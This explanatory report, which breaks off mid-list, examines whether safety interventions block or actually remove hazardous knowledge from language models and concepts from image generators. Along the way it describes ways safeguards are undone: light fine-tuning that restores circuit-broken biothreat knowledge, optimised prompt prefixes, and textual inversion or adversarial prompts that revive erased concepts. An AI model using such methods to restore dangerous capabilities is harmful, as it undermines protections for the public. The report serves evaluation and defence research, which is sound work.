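# Blocking access to knowledge and removing it: what safety interventions do to AI models

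## What is inside these models, and where can an intervention act?

Developers use safety interventions to stop AI models from giving dangerous help or producing unwanted content. Some interventions block access to a capability, which stays in the model but is no longer reached or expressed. Others aim to remove the capability, so that anyone who wants it back has to teach it to the model again. The two can look the same in ordinary use, but the difference appears when someone retrains the model, edits it or gives it new inputs.

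In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered text and then applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material. For another, they removed documents on dual-use biology (biology that can serve medicine or weapons) from the data before training. Both models did badly on questions about biological threats. The researchers then trained both a little further on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to such threats. The circuit-broken model soon began to answer the questions again, but the filtered model's scores did not improve.

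Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects can hardly have taught the circuit-broken model specialist virology, so the knowledge was probably there all along. EleutherAI, the research group behind the models, adds in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that a user with no hazardous data can undo this kind of safeguard, even by accident.

These results come from small models and a single subject, but other work supports them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports retraining models on medical text, the subject they were supposed to lack. A model treated after training regained the subject almost at once, while models trained on filtered data regained it gradually. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) start from the same contrast.

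### Weights and activations

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple computing units with connections running from each layer to the next. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every user and every prompt until someone trains or edits the model again. The weights hold what the model has learned, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts them at the centre of the debate over releasing models openly. O'Brien and colleagues' models have 6.9 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights.

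Activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular prompt. In the simplest case a layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W and applies a simple function f to the result:

h = f(Wx)

The layer's weights W are the same for a question about cooking and a question about anthrax, but its activation h differs. An intervention can therefore change the activations that a hazardous question produces while leaving most of what the weights encode intact.

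The models in the opening case have 32 layers, and at each layer every piece of text has a list of 4,096 numbers, called an activation. One can treat this list as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across all the numbers. To measure how much of a direction d an activation h contains, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products.

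Directions are useful because some of them track a recognisable property of the text. In an early version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave a model two prompts, one telling it that it was a novice at some subject and the other that it was an expert, and subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. The difference points from expertise towards ignorance. They then trained the model to move its activations on hazardous text in that direction. This makes the model behave more like a novice, but it does not by itself show whether the expert's knowledge has been removed from the weights.

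### From a prompt to a text

A language model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The layers transform these lists one after another. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, a mechanism called attention lets the computation for one token draw on the other tokens that matter to it. At the end the model assigns a score z to every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

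p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats these steps many times to produce a whole answer. What people call the model's knowledge of a virus is the tendency of its weights to give high scores to the right words after the right prompt. The network contains no stored sentences about the virus.

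Training produces that tendency. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the model predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on much less data and for a narrower purpose. It may adjust all the weights or only a small set of added ones. Developers use it to turn a raw model into a helpful assistant and to teach it to refuse some requests, but other people can use it to undo those changes.

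Fine-tuning a model takes far less compute than training it from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues report that training one of their models took about 15,600 hours of chip time, while their longest fine-tuning runs took 17 hours on two chips. This difference matters for safety because an attacker who can restore a capability by fine-tuning gets the benefit of the original training with very little compute.

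### From noise to an image

Most work on concept erasure, which means changing an image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style or kind of content, concerns diffusion models. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty Space*, describe how these work. During training, a procedure adds random noise to an image x₀ in many small steps until only noise, x_T, remains. A network learns the reverse. Given a noisy image xₜ, the step number t and a text prompt c, it works out a slightly cleaner image xₜ₋₁. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and repeats the cleaning step until an image emerges. The probability of the whole sequence is

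p(x₀, …, x_T | c) = p(x_T) · ∏ₜ p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

The prompt c appears in every factor of the product, so the text guides each step of the cleaning. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and cross-attention layers inside the image network link those numbers to regions of the picture. These layers are attractive to edit because a small change there can alter what the model draws for the words "Van Gogh" without retraining the whole generator.

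### Where an intervention can act

Developers have five main places to intervene:

- The training data: they can take out the target material before the model learns from it.
- The weights: they can alter a finished model, as unlearning and concept erasure do, so that it stops showing chosen knowledge or content.
- The internal representations: they can disrupt the activations that hazardous text normally produces, as circuit breaking does.
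- The decision to refuse: they can train the model to decline a request that it would otherwise be able to answer.
- The tools around the model: they can limit its web search, its files and its power to run code, or put filters on what goes in and out.

The places where interventions act overlap. Circuit breaking and refusal training also change weights, because fine-tuning can make lasting changes only through the weights. The list sorts interventions by what they aim at, which may differ from what they achieve. A method designed to remove knowledge may only block access to it.

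None of the five is dependable alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, finds data filtering promising but costly and prone to errors at scale. It also finds that current unlearning methods can fail under pressure and damage other abilities, and that attackers keep finding new ways around refusal training. Even a model that lacks the knowledge can use it when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A search tool could supply such a passage to a filtered model.

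### Three levels of access

How much an intervention has to withstand depends on what the attacker can touch.

A person with prompt-only access types into a chat window or sends text through a programming interface, and receives text back, sometimes with token scores. They cannot see or change the activations or weights. The provider can screen every request and answer, and can close the account. A customer could not use such an interface to retrain a circuit-broken model on Wikipedia, as in the opening case.

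Fine-tuning through a provider goes further, because it lets the customer change the model without holding a copy of it. The customer supplies training examples, and the provider runs the training and hosts the result. Such training is enough to weaken a safeguard, but the provider still controls what it serves. Li and colleagues propose that providers apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before anyone uses the model. They would also let approved users, such as virologists and security researchers, use a version without unlearning, so that defenders do not lose dual-use knowledge.

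The developer loses that control once someone else has the weights. The holder can read activations, edit any weight, switch off outside filters and retrain the model in private for as long as they have the money and data. Anyone can get this access to an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for download and cannot recall the copies. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that security at some companies may not stop a sophisticated attacker. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their unlearning method did not prevent an open model from relearning the hazardous material.

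### WMDP, the usual test

To tell whether any of these interventions has worked, researchers need a measure of hazardous knowledge that is safe to publish. The common choice is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues built for over $200,000. The published version has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The score is the share of questions answered correctly, so blind guessing scores 25%. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-made implementation from the UK AI Security Institute, uses the same scoring. Work on unlearning still relies on the benchmark, including the recent *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

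The questions are a proxy. They cover knowledge that comes before, is close to or forms part of what a weapon-maker would need, and the experts who wrote them removed anything sensitive. Li and colleagues tested the proxy with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions stand in for more dangerous ones of the same kind.

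A WMDP score is not evidence about what a person could do with the model. *SciHazard* (2026) criticises WMDP for testing only the recall of hazardous knowledge, and Li and colleagues themselves say that a high-scoring model may lack the reasoning to put the facts together. They take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge, but concede that a model may hold more than its answers reveal. A low score therefore doesn't distinguish blocked knowledge from removed knowledge.

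Models can also get some multiple-choice questions right from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part, higher than the 40% their most heavily filtered model scored on the full set. When they gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three correctly answered a question about what a certain enzyme does when influenza A copies itself. The correct option is the longest of the four and the only one that describes a virus copying RNA from RNA.

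In response, O'Brien and colleagues set aside the 405 biology questions that all three models had guessed, which left 868. Their unfiltered model got 73% of the guessable questions right and 43% of the rest, while the heavily filtered one got 49% and 35%. They also built a 1,076-question version that gives the model each answer option separately. The software calculates the probability the model assigns to each one, adjusts for length and takes the most probable. On this version the unfiltered model scored 36% and the heavily filtered one 24%, no better than chance.

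Setting questions aside in this way may exclude too many. *BenchMarker* (2026) points out that a model can sometimes reconstruct the missing question from the options and then answer it from real knowledge, which is legitimate. It therefore counts a question as flawed only if the model answers correctly from the options and fails to guess the question. O'Brien and colleagues did not apply this second condition, so some of the 405 questions they discarded may have been fair tests.

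Shortcuts can also distort the measurement of recovery. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined individual cybersecurity questions after an attack on an unlearned model. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, compared with 14% of the other 7. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of the apparent recovery of knowledge is a recovered ability to guess. This is less of a concern for the opening case than for most, because O'Brien and colleagues used the two cleaned-up versions of the test.

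## What does it mean to remove knowledge rather than block it?

A low score is equally consistent with blocked and removed knowledge, so researchers need a definition of removal that does not depend on the score. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace a similar distinction, between stored and accessible memories, back to psychology from the 1960s and earlier. Four definitions are in use for AI models, and they classify easy cases the same way but differ on hard ones.

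### No information in the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a single question: was the World Health Organization founded in 1948 or in 1949? Imagine two worlds that differ only in the answer. In each world a developer trains a model and then applies the same unlearning method. If the method removes the fact, nobody who inspects the treated weights can do better than guess which world they came from. In symbols,

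I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the trained weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the answer. The letter I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For a question with two equally likely answers it runs from 0 to 1 bit.

The standard is strong because it covers every way of reading the weights, including ways nobody has invented yet. For the same reason, nobody can check it directly. Mutual information compares many possible outcomes, but a developer has only one model. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) had already acknowledged this problem in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. The definition also puts no limit on collateral damage. For example, they point out that adding enough random noise to all the weights makes the network forget the target completely, along with everything else.

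### Equivalence to a model that never saw the material

The older definition comes from privacy law, where a person may ask a company to delete their data. Take a training set D and a forget set F inside it. A treated model Θ′ should be indistinguishable from a model Θ_R that someone trained from scratch on D without F. Training involves chance, so the comparison is between the distributions L of possible results:

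Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ

Here Dist is a measure of distance and τ is a tolerance, which is zero for exact unlearning. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this guarantee. By their standard, WMDP measures whether a capability has been suppressed rather than unlearning, because its questions are not tied to a precisely specified set of training documents.

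Golatkar and colleagues linked the two definitions by proving that the information anyone can extract about the forgotten data is at most the statistical distance between the treated weights and the weights of a model that never saw those data. If the distance is zero, no one can extract anything about the forgotten data beyond what the remaining data supply. The reverse does not hold, since a network full of noise contains no information about the forgotten data but does not resemble a normally trained model.

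The link also depends on comparing weights. Yoon and colleagues allow a comparison of behaviour instead, which is a much weaker test. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to match almost perfectly the outputs of a model that had never been trained on a subject, and it still relearned that subject much faster than the model it matched.

Removing a set of documents F from the training data doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge in them. If a paper in F describes a virus and a textbook outside F does too, a model retrained without F can still answer questions about the virus. That result is correct if the goal is to delete the paper, but it doesn't help someone worried about the virus. Safety work therefore needs a different version of the never-trained comparison. Lee and colleagues use one, comparing with a model trained on data from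 which they removed everything directly related to the unwanted capability, whichever document it came from.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no inspection of a model's final weights can establish unlearning, because different training sets can produce the same weights. A developer could look up each training step that used the forget set, find other examples that would have changed the weights in the same way, and declare the untouched model already unlearned. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure. This matters a great deal to a person who wants to know whether a company used their data, but less for hazardous knowledge, because weights that encode how to make a weapon are dangerous whatever data produced them.

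### Absence from every layer

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use activations to distinguish deletion from suppression in image classifiers. They call it deletion when the features specific to a class disappear from all layers, and suppression when the middle layers still carry those features and only the output masks them. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect suppression. A developer can make very little of a sensitive concept show at the output by changing only the decoder, the last part of the network. But that change cannot reduce how much of the concept remains in the hidden representations, because that depends on the layers before the decoder.

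Removal can mean that the knowledge is absent from a model's layers, or that the model is equivalent to one never trained on it, and these two standards can conflict. Jang and colleagues took a pretrained image model and trained it further without the target class. They could still restore the class by steering the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate features. The useful features came from pre-training, so whether the model counts as never trained on the class depends on whether pre-training is included.

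A search through activations can also miss knowledge stored in the weights. Deeb and Roger note that probes, which are used to read information from activations, do poorly on models treated with a method that perturbs the activations on harmful prompts. Cleverly written prompts can still extract the knowledge from those models.

In other cases, knowledge can't be fully removed without damaging something else the model has learned. In *Hidden, not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied small networks that store two features, A and B, as opposite directions along one axis. Deleting B's direction also deletes A's, and when they did this, the error on A roughly doubled.

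### Relearning at full cost

The last definition, which is the most practical, counts knowledge as gone if teaching it to the treated model takes as much training as teaching it for the first time. This matches what an attacker cares about, and anyone with a copy of the weights can measure it. But Deeb and Roger point out that relearning time means little without a baseline. If a model regains a subject after a hundred training steps, that may be suspiciously fast or normal. The comparison has to be with a model that has the same general training and lacks only the target knowledge. A blank network won't do, because a model already trained on general biology will learn virology faster.

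A model could also meet this definition while its weights still held every fact. Some methods aim to make fine-tuning itself slow or unstable, which could be enough for a model to pass, but an attacker who found better training settings would recover all the facts.

### A toy memory

A key-value memory is about the simplest system in which storing a fact is separate from retrieving it. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) uses the same idea to describe forgetting as a failure to retrieve a trace that is still stored. The small memory below is invented for illustration, but its keys have the same structure as those in a model by Palit and colleagues.

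Let the list of numbers u stand for a topic, such as virology, and let e₁, e₂ and so on stand for individual facts. These lists are orthonormal: multiplying any of them by itself, entry by entry, and adding up gives 1, and doing the same with two different ones gives 0. A question about fact i has the key

kᵢ = u + eᵢ

A table of weights W turns keys into answers. It stores the answer vᵢ on the part of the key that belongs to the fact and nothing on the part that belongs to the topic:

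Weᵢ = vᵢ and Wu = 0, so Wkᵢ = vᵢ

Now block the topic. Choose any fixed list g of length 1 and a strength c, and subtract c·g·uᵀ from W. Every key contains u exactly once, so every answer changes by the same amount:

(W − c·g·uᵀ)kᵢ = vᵢ − c·g

If c is large, all the answers look like nonsense, but the stored values are unchanged. Anyone who multiplies the blocked weights by eᵢ alone recovers vᵢ exactly.

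Suppose an attacker knows n of the answers and retrains the memory on them. The change in the weights, Δ, has to cancel the disturbance on those n keys, so Δkᵢ = c·g for each of them. Many changes would do this. The smallest one, measured by the sum of the squared entries, is also the one that ordinary gradient descent on squared error reaches in a linear memory:

Δ = c·g·aᵀ, where a = (k₁ + … + kₙ)/(n + 1)

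To check it, multiply a by one of the retrained keys. That key gives 2 with itself, since it shares both u and its own e, and 1 with each of the other n − 1 keys. The total is n + 1, and dividing by n + 1 gives 1, as required. An untouched key kₘ shares only u with each of the n retrained keys, so it gives n/(n + 1). The memory's answer to the untouched question becomes

vₘ − c·g/(n + 1)

Retraining on one fact removes half of the disturbance from each of the other facts. Retraining on four removes 80%, and retraining on 99 removes 99%. The attacker never supplied vₘ, so anything that becomes readable was already in the model.

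Deletion gives a different result. Set every stored value to zero and the memory is identical to one that never learned the facts. The smallest change that teaches it the same n answers makes it reply to the untouched question with

(v₁ + … + vₙ)/(n + 1)

This is a blend of the answers that the attacker put in, and it contains nothing of vₘ.

The exact fractions are specific to the toy model, and they shrink when facts have less in common. In Palit and colleagues' version, the shared part of the key can vary in size. If it makes up a tenth of the key's squared length, retraining on four facts removes only about 31% of the disturbance to the other facts.

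A developer could even use a secret rule to generate a different disturbance for each fact. Retraining on some facts would then not help recover the rest, so the memory would pass a relearning test, but anyone who found the rule could subtract the disturbances and recover every value. Deeb and Roger concede that their own test on real models, which retrains on some facts and checks others, has the same limitation. It might recover nothing if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network. Successful recovery is therefore much better evidence that knowledge was blocked than failed recovery is that it was removed.

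### Facts that follow from other facts

The toy example assumes that no answer gives away another, which is often false. Suppose a developer wants to remove from a model the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Yoon and colleagues ask whether the model should also stop producing the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. If the model retains that fact and the fact that the tower is in Paris, the removed fact can be inferred in one step. So no treatment can keep both supporting facts and make I(U(θ); Y) zero.

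One response is to count only the information that the weights reveal beyond what the remaining data would. As Golatkar and colleagues observe, a person who has never seen a particular set of face photographs can still infer that the faces have two eyes. Deeb and Roger go further and apply their definition only to answers that are practically impossible to guess.

That is convenient for research but does not solve the safety problem, because a hazardous fact is just as dangerous when a model infers it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) showed that language models can infer facts that no training document states. Models trained only on an unnamed city's distances from other cities could identify the unnamed city as Paris, and models trained on single coin flips could tell whether the coin was biased. These are small, well-defined puzzles, and the missing step in making a weapon may be far harder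 to infer, but models reason much better now than they did in 2024.

The alternative is to remove a fact along with some of the facts that support it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a method that searches for the chains of reasoning by which a model could rebuild a fact, arranges them as a network and finds a minimum cut, the smallest set of links whose removal breaks every chain. This should give deeper forgetting, but the model also loses some supporting facts that may be harmless and useful.

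*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses Spiderman to show how hard it is to decide what to remove. If a developer deletes every copyrighted picture of the character, photographs of people in costume may remain, and an image generator can still learn to draw him from those. Deleting comic books, spiders and everything red and blue as well would remove far more than intended.

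They also observe that a model trained without a certain phone number may still produce it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. If the model is no more likely to produce that number than any other in the same format, the output is a lucky guess and not a failure of removal.

### Skills

Y has a clear meaning for a fact such as a founding year, because the question has one answer. Its meaning is less clear for a skill such as multiplication, where one procedure answers endless questions. Every worked multiplication teaches that procedure, so there is no way to train a model on part of the skill and test it for the rest. Deeb and Roger accept that their approach does not cover skills such as coding, and they filtered the WMDP questions partly because some of them test skills.

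A treated model can still be compared with one that was never trained on the skill. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean text and a second on English alone. For arithmetic, they trained the comparison model on addition and subtraction but not on multiplication or division. Both the treated model and its comparison will learn from further training on the same Korean text or multiplication problems, but if the treated model learns faster, it probably retained some of the skill.

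A model can also keep a skill after losing the examples that taught it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on another firm's mathematical reasoning without permission and then has to undo that training. Making the model fail on the problems in that material achieves little if it is still better at new problems than it would have been without the training. Making a weapon probably takes skills such as troubleshooting as well as facts, so tests of separate facts cover only part of what a safety intervention should remove.

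### Partial removal

Most treatments probably fall somewhere between a perfect block and complete removal. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels: suppressed behaviour, weakened knowledge and true forgetting. It describes true forgetting as an open challenge for large models.

Blocking and loss can also happen together. Palit and colleagues studied accidental forgetting by fine-tuning OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, on facts about invented people. Its recall of older facts collapsed early in training. When the researchers subtracted a single dominant direction from the change in each table of weights, the model could again recall most of the older facts. Subtracting a random direction of the same size did not restore them. This resembles the toy's block, which also acts along one direction. A slower loss remained after the repair and grew with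 further training, because each fact had also drifted in its own way.

Samanta and colleagues measured intermediate cases. They trained their small networks, which squeeze 16 features into four numbers and rebuild them, to stop reporting feature B. They scored how well the output separated inputs with B from inputs without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the squeezing stage was frozen during this training, the networks scored 0.505. Restoring one number, the output's bias, raised the score to 0.815, but at a setting with about 1% false alarms, the repaired networks caught only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. When the training could also change the squeezing stage, restoring the bias had no effect. Even where B had faded inside a network, more flexible predictors still found traces of it.

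How much the remaining knowledge matters depends on what it is used for. Suppose each answer in the toy memory is a list of ten numbers, and the treatment erases six of them before adding the block. Retraining on other facts undoes most of the block but doesn't restore the six erased numbers. The remaining four may be enough to pick the right answer out of four options, which takes only two bits, but far too few to write the answer out in full. The same memory would therefore look almost untouched on a multiple-choice test but badly damaged on an open question.

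Removal is therefore relative to a target and a budget. The target says which facts or skills should go and how much of them counts as having them. The budget says how much data, computing power and effort an attacker may spend. A claim of removal then has this form: for every attack A within the budget,

score(A(treated model)) ≤ score(A(never-trained model)) + ε

where the score measures the target and ε is a small tolerance. The budget is essential because with unlimited data and computing power an attacker can teach the target to either model, and the comparison no longer shows anything. No one can try every attack, so tests can refute such a claim but can only make it more plausible, never prove it.

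### Two rules for a valid test

A test of whether a model still has some knowledge must not teach it that knowledge. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) explicitly assumes that the retraining data give no direct information about the test questions. Deeb and Roger build this condition into their design by splitting independent facts into a training set and a test set.

Prompts can break the rule as well. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines an attack that puts 100 specially optimised tokens in front of each WMDP biology question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry roughly 1,500 bits. The attack achieved about 55% accuracy on some 1,300 four-option questions. Encoding that many answers takes around 1,430 bits, so the string could contain them all.

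That calculation shows only how much information the string could carry, so Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a copy of a small model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then optimised a string on that copy. Putting this string in front of the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers over from the copy, though it may also have helped the original model express knowledge it already had. Feng and colleagues propose that every test should have a stated injection budget, a limit on how much information the tester may put in.

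A test also needs a comparison model that was never trained on the knowledge in question. When the toy memory is retrained after deletion, it produces a blend of the supplied answers, which includes anything they all have in common. An empty memory would improve just as much. Feng and colleagues found this effect with TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on some of the questions. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions about other authors, whom it could not have known about. A researcher who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might have taken it for recovered knowledge.

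Deeb and Roger ran this check on a list of random names and birth years. They took a model that had never seen the list, trained it on some of the people, and tested it on the rest. It scored at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so new learning would be unlikely to explain a much higher score from an unlearned model.

To compare a large model with a version that never trained on the material in question, researchers would have to repeat the most expensive stage of training. Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes, such as a smaller-scale retraining or a copy of the model saved before it trained on the material, as long as researchers say what the substitute stands for. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are unusual because they allow the comparison for hazardous biology without a substitute.

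## Do cross-attention edits remove a concept from an image generator?

Like the toy memory in the previous section, a cross-attention layer in an image generator uses tables of weights to turn an input into a value. Some concept-erasure methods rewrite those tables so that a concept's name produces a different value. These edits are fast and usually leave other pictures almost as good as before. The best-known method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), mostly blocks access to the concept. The generator stops drawing it on request but still draws it from other inputs. A few other methods resist those inputs better, but they damage much more of what the generator can draw.

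### How words reach the picture

Most of the experiments below use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight generator. Its text encoder turns each token of the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers c. In every cross-attention layer of the image network, two tables of weights turn that embedding into a key and a value:

k = W_k c and v = W_v c

Each region of the half-finished picture supplies another list, called a query. *AnyEdit* (2024) gives the standard formula for combining the three:

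output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. The product QKᵀ contains a score for each pair of region and token. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. Softmax then turns each region's scores into shares that add up to 1, and the region receives a mixture of the tokens' values in those proportions. For the prompt "a church by a lake", the keys determine which regions draw on the token "church", and the values determine what those regions get from it.

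The model uses the tables W_k and W_v only to multiply and add, so a developer can calculate the best new table for a given purpose directly, without training.

### The UCE edit

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced UCE. The developer chooses a target concept, a guide concept to put in its place and a list of concepts to preserve. To erase Van Gogh's style, for example, the guide might be the plain word "art". Write c for the target's embedding, g for the guide's and p for that of a preserved concept. For each table W_old, the method finds the new table W that minimises the following loss, as Novello and Tonello set it out:

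L(W) = Σ‖Wc − W_old g‖² + λ₁ Σ‖Wp − W_old p‖² + λ₂ ‖W − W_old‖²

The first term is small when the target's name produces the guide's old value. The term with λ₁ is small when the preserved concepts keep their values, and the term with λ₂ penalises any change to the table.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero. Leaving out a common factor of 2, this means

Σ(Wc − W_old g)cᵀ + λ₁ Σ(Wp − W_old p)pᵀ + λ₂(W − W_old) = 0

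Moving everything that contains W to one side gives WB = W_old A, where

A = Σgcᵀ + λ₁ Σppᵀ + λ₂I

B = Σccᵀ + λ₁ Σppᵀ + λ₂I

and I is the identity table, which leaves any list unchanged. The new table is therefore

W = W_old A B⁻¹

The λ₂ term guarantees that B has an inverse. A differs from B only in having the guide in place of the target, so if the guide and the target were the same concept, the table would not change. The whole calculation takes less than a minute.

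### A small case

Take a table with three inputs and two outputs:

W_old = [[1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 0]]

Suppose the later layers draw a church when they receive the value (1, 0) and an ordinary building when they receive (0, 1). The table turns the embedding of "church", (1, 0, 0), into (1, 0) and the embedding of "building", (0, 1, 0), into (0, 1). The remaining input, (0, 0, 1), is the embedding of a description that doesn't use the word "church", but the table also turns it into (1, 0).

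The developer sends "church" to the value of "building" and preserves the other two inputs. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0, which is safe here because the three inputs cover the whole space, B is the identity table and the formula gives

W_new = [[0, 0, 1], [1, 1, 0]]

The edit succeeds. "Church" now produces (0, 1), so the generator draws an ordinary building, and "building" works as before. But the description (0, 0, 1) still produces (1, 0), the old value of "church", which the later layers still turn into a church.

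Even if the developer preserves no other concepts, the description still produces (1, 0) with any positive λ₂, because the smallest sufficient change alters the table only along the target's own embedding. A positive λ₂ also leaves some of the target's old value behind. With λ₂ at 0.5, the setting that *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) used for UCE, "church" would produce (1/3, 2/3). A longer embedding would leave a smaller share of the old value.

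The edit only partly changes the output for inputs that partly resemble the name. The embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8) produced (1.4, 0) before the edit and produces (0.8, 0.6) after it, a mixture of church and building. Edits show a similar weakness with real prompts. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* reports that paraphrases which evoke a concept without naming it consistently get past existing closed-form edits, which use a direct formula like this one.

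The small case has only one table, but a real generator has many cross-attention layers, and a single input would have to produce suitable keys and values in all of them. Only experiments can show whether such inputs exist.

### Other ways to erase a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) reaches its new weights by fine-tuning. At each cleaning step, a diffusion model predicts the noise to take away. The model can make this prediction with the prompt or without it, and the difference between the two predictions points towards whatever the prompt describes. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original model, whose predictions are written ε₀ below, and trains the edited model to match a target that *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives as

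ε₀(xₜ, t) − η[ε₀(xₜ, c, t) − ε₀(xₜ, t)]

where η sets the strength. When the prompt names the concept, the edited model steers away from it.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced two variants of a method called ESD. It used ESD-x, which changes only the cross-attention layers, to erase artists' styles. ESD-u changes the other layers of the image network and is suited to erasing content such as nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

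| Method | How it works | Weights it changes |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | Calculates tables that send the target's name to another concept | Cross-attention keys and values |
| RECE | Repeats a similar edit, each time against a newly found embedding that revives the concept | Cross-attention |
| ESD-x | Fine-tunes the model to steer away from the concept | Cross-attention |
| ESD-u | Uses the same training target as ESD-x | Image network except cross-attention |
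| Gradient ascent | Reverses ordinary training on pictures of the concept | Image network |
| Task vector | Fine-tunes a copy to draw the concept more often, then subtracts the change from the original | Image network |
| STEREO | Searches for prompts that revive the concept, then fine-tunes against them | Image network |

The task vector is θ⁺ − θ, where θ is the original model's weights and θ⁺ is the copy's. The erased model has the weights θ − α(θ⁺ − θ), where α sets how far the method moves the weights in the direction opposite to the task vector.

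### Finding another way in

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, looked for inputs that revive erased concepts. For UCE and ESD, they used textual inversion, which adds a new word and adjusts its embedding until the generator reproduces some example pictures, without changing the generator's weights. This requires a copy of the model, not just the ability to prompt it.

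The unedited generator produced a recognisable object in 77.9% of images, averaged over ten kinds of object. UCE reduced this to 2.9%, and the invented words raised it again to 59.4%. For ESD, the figures were 0.2% and 60.1%. For two celebrities, the invented words raised the rate under UCE from 0% to 62.3%. Pham and colleagues also bypassed the five other methods they tried, though some needed a modified search.

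An invented word, like an optimised string of tokens, might itself supply the missing concept. To check this, Pham and colleagues tried textual inversion on concepts that Stable Diffusion had probably never seen. They also trained two small generators of handwritten digits, one on every digit and one with a digit left out. In both experiments, textual inversion worked significantly worse on the missing concepts. Invented words therefore depend heavily on what the generator has already learned, though they may still add some detail.

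The invented words also worked in the unedited generator. The same is true in the small case, where (0, 0, 1) produces (1, 0) under both the old table and the new one. If the edit had destroyed the concept and the invented words had rebuilt it, we would have little reason to expect them to produce it in the unedited generator too. Pham and colleagues conclude that current methods act much like a filter on the input.

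### Thirteen concepts and seven methods

Textual inversion tests only one route back to a concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested several in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (NeurIPS 2025). They erased ten objects, including a church, a golf ball and a French horn, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The study covers the seven methods in the table above and more than 100,000 generated images.

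They propose that erasure can work in two ways. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt steers the generator, which may leave the concept intact. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers towards the concept, but the generator is now unlikely to draw it and produces something similar instead. Avoidance blocks access to the concept. "Destruction" is less clearly removal in this report's sense, because a generator that is very unlikely to draw a church may still have weights from which someone could quickly restore that ability.

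The probes work as follows:

- Textual inversion invents a word, as in Pham and colleagues' study.
- UnlearnDiffAtk searches for adversarial prompts.
- The noise probe adds extra random noise after each cleaning step, so that the generator explores more possible pictures. It makes 24 pictures for each prompt and keeps the one that best matches the concept.
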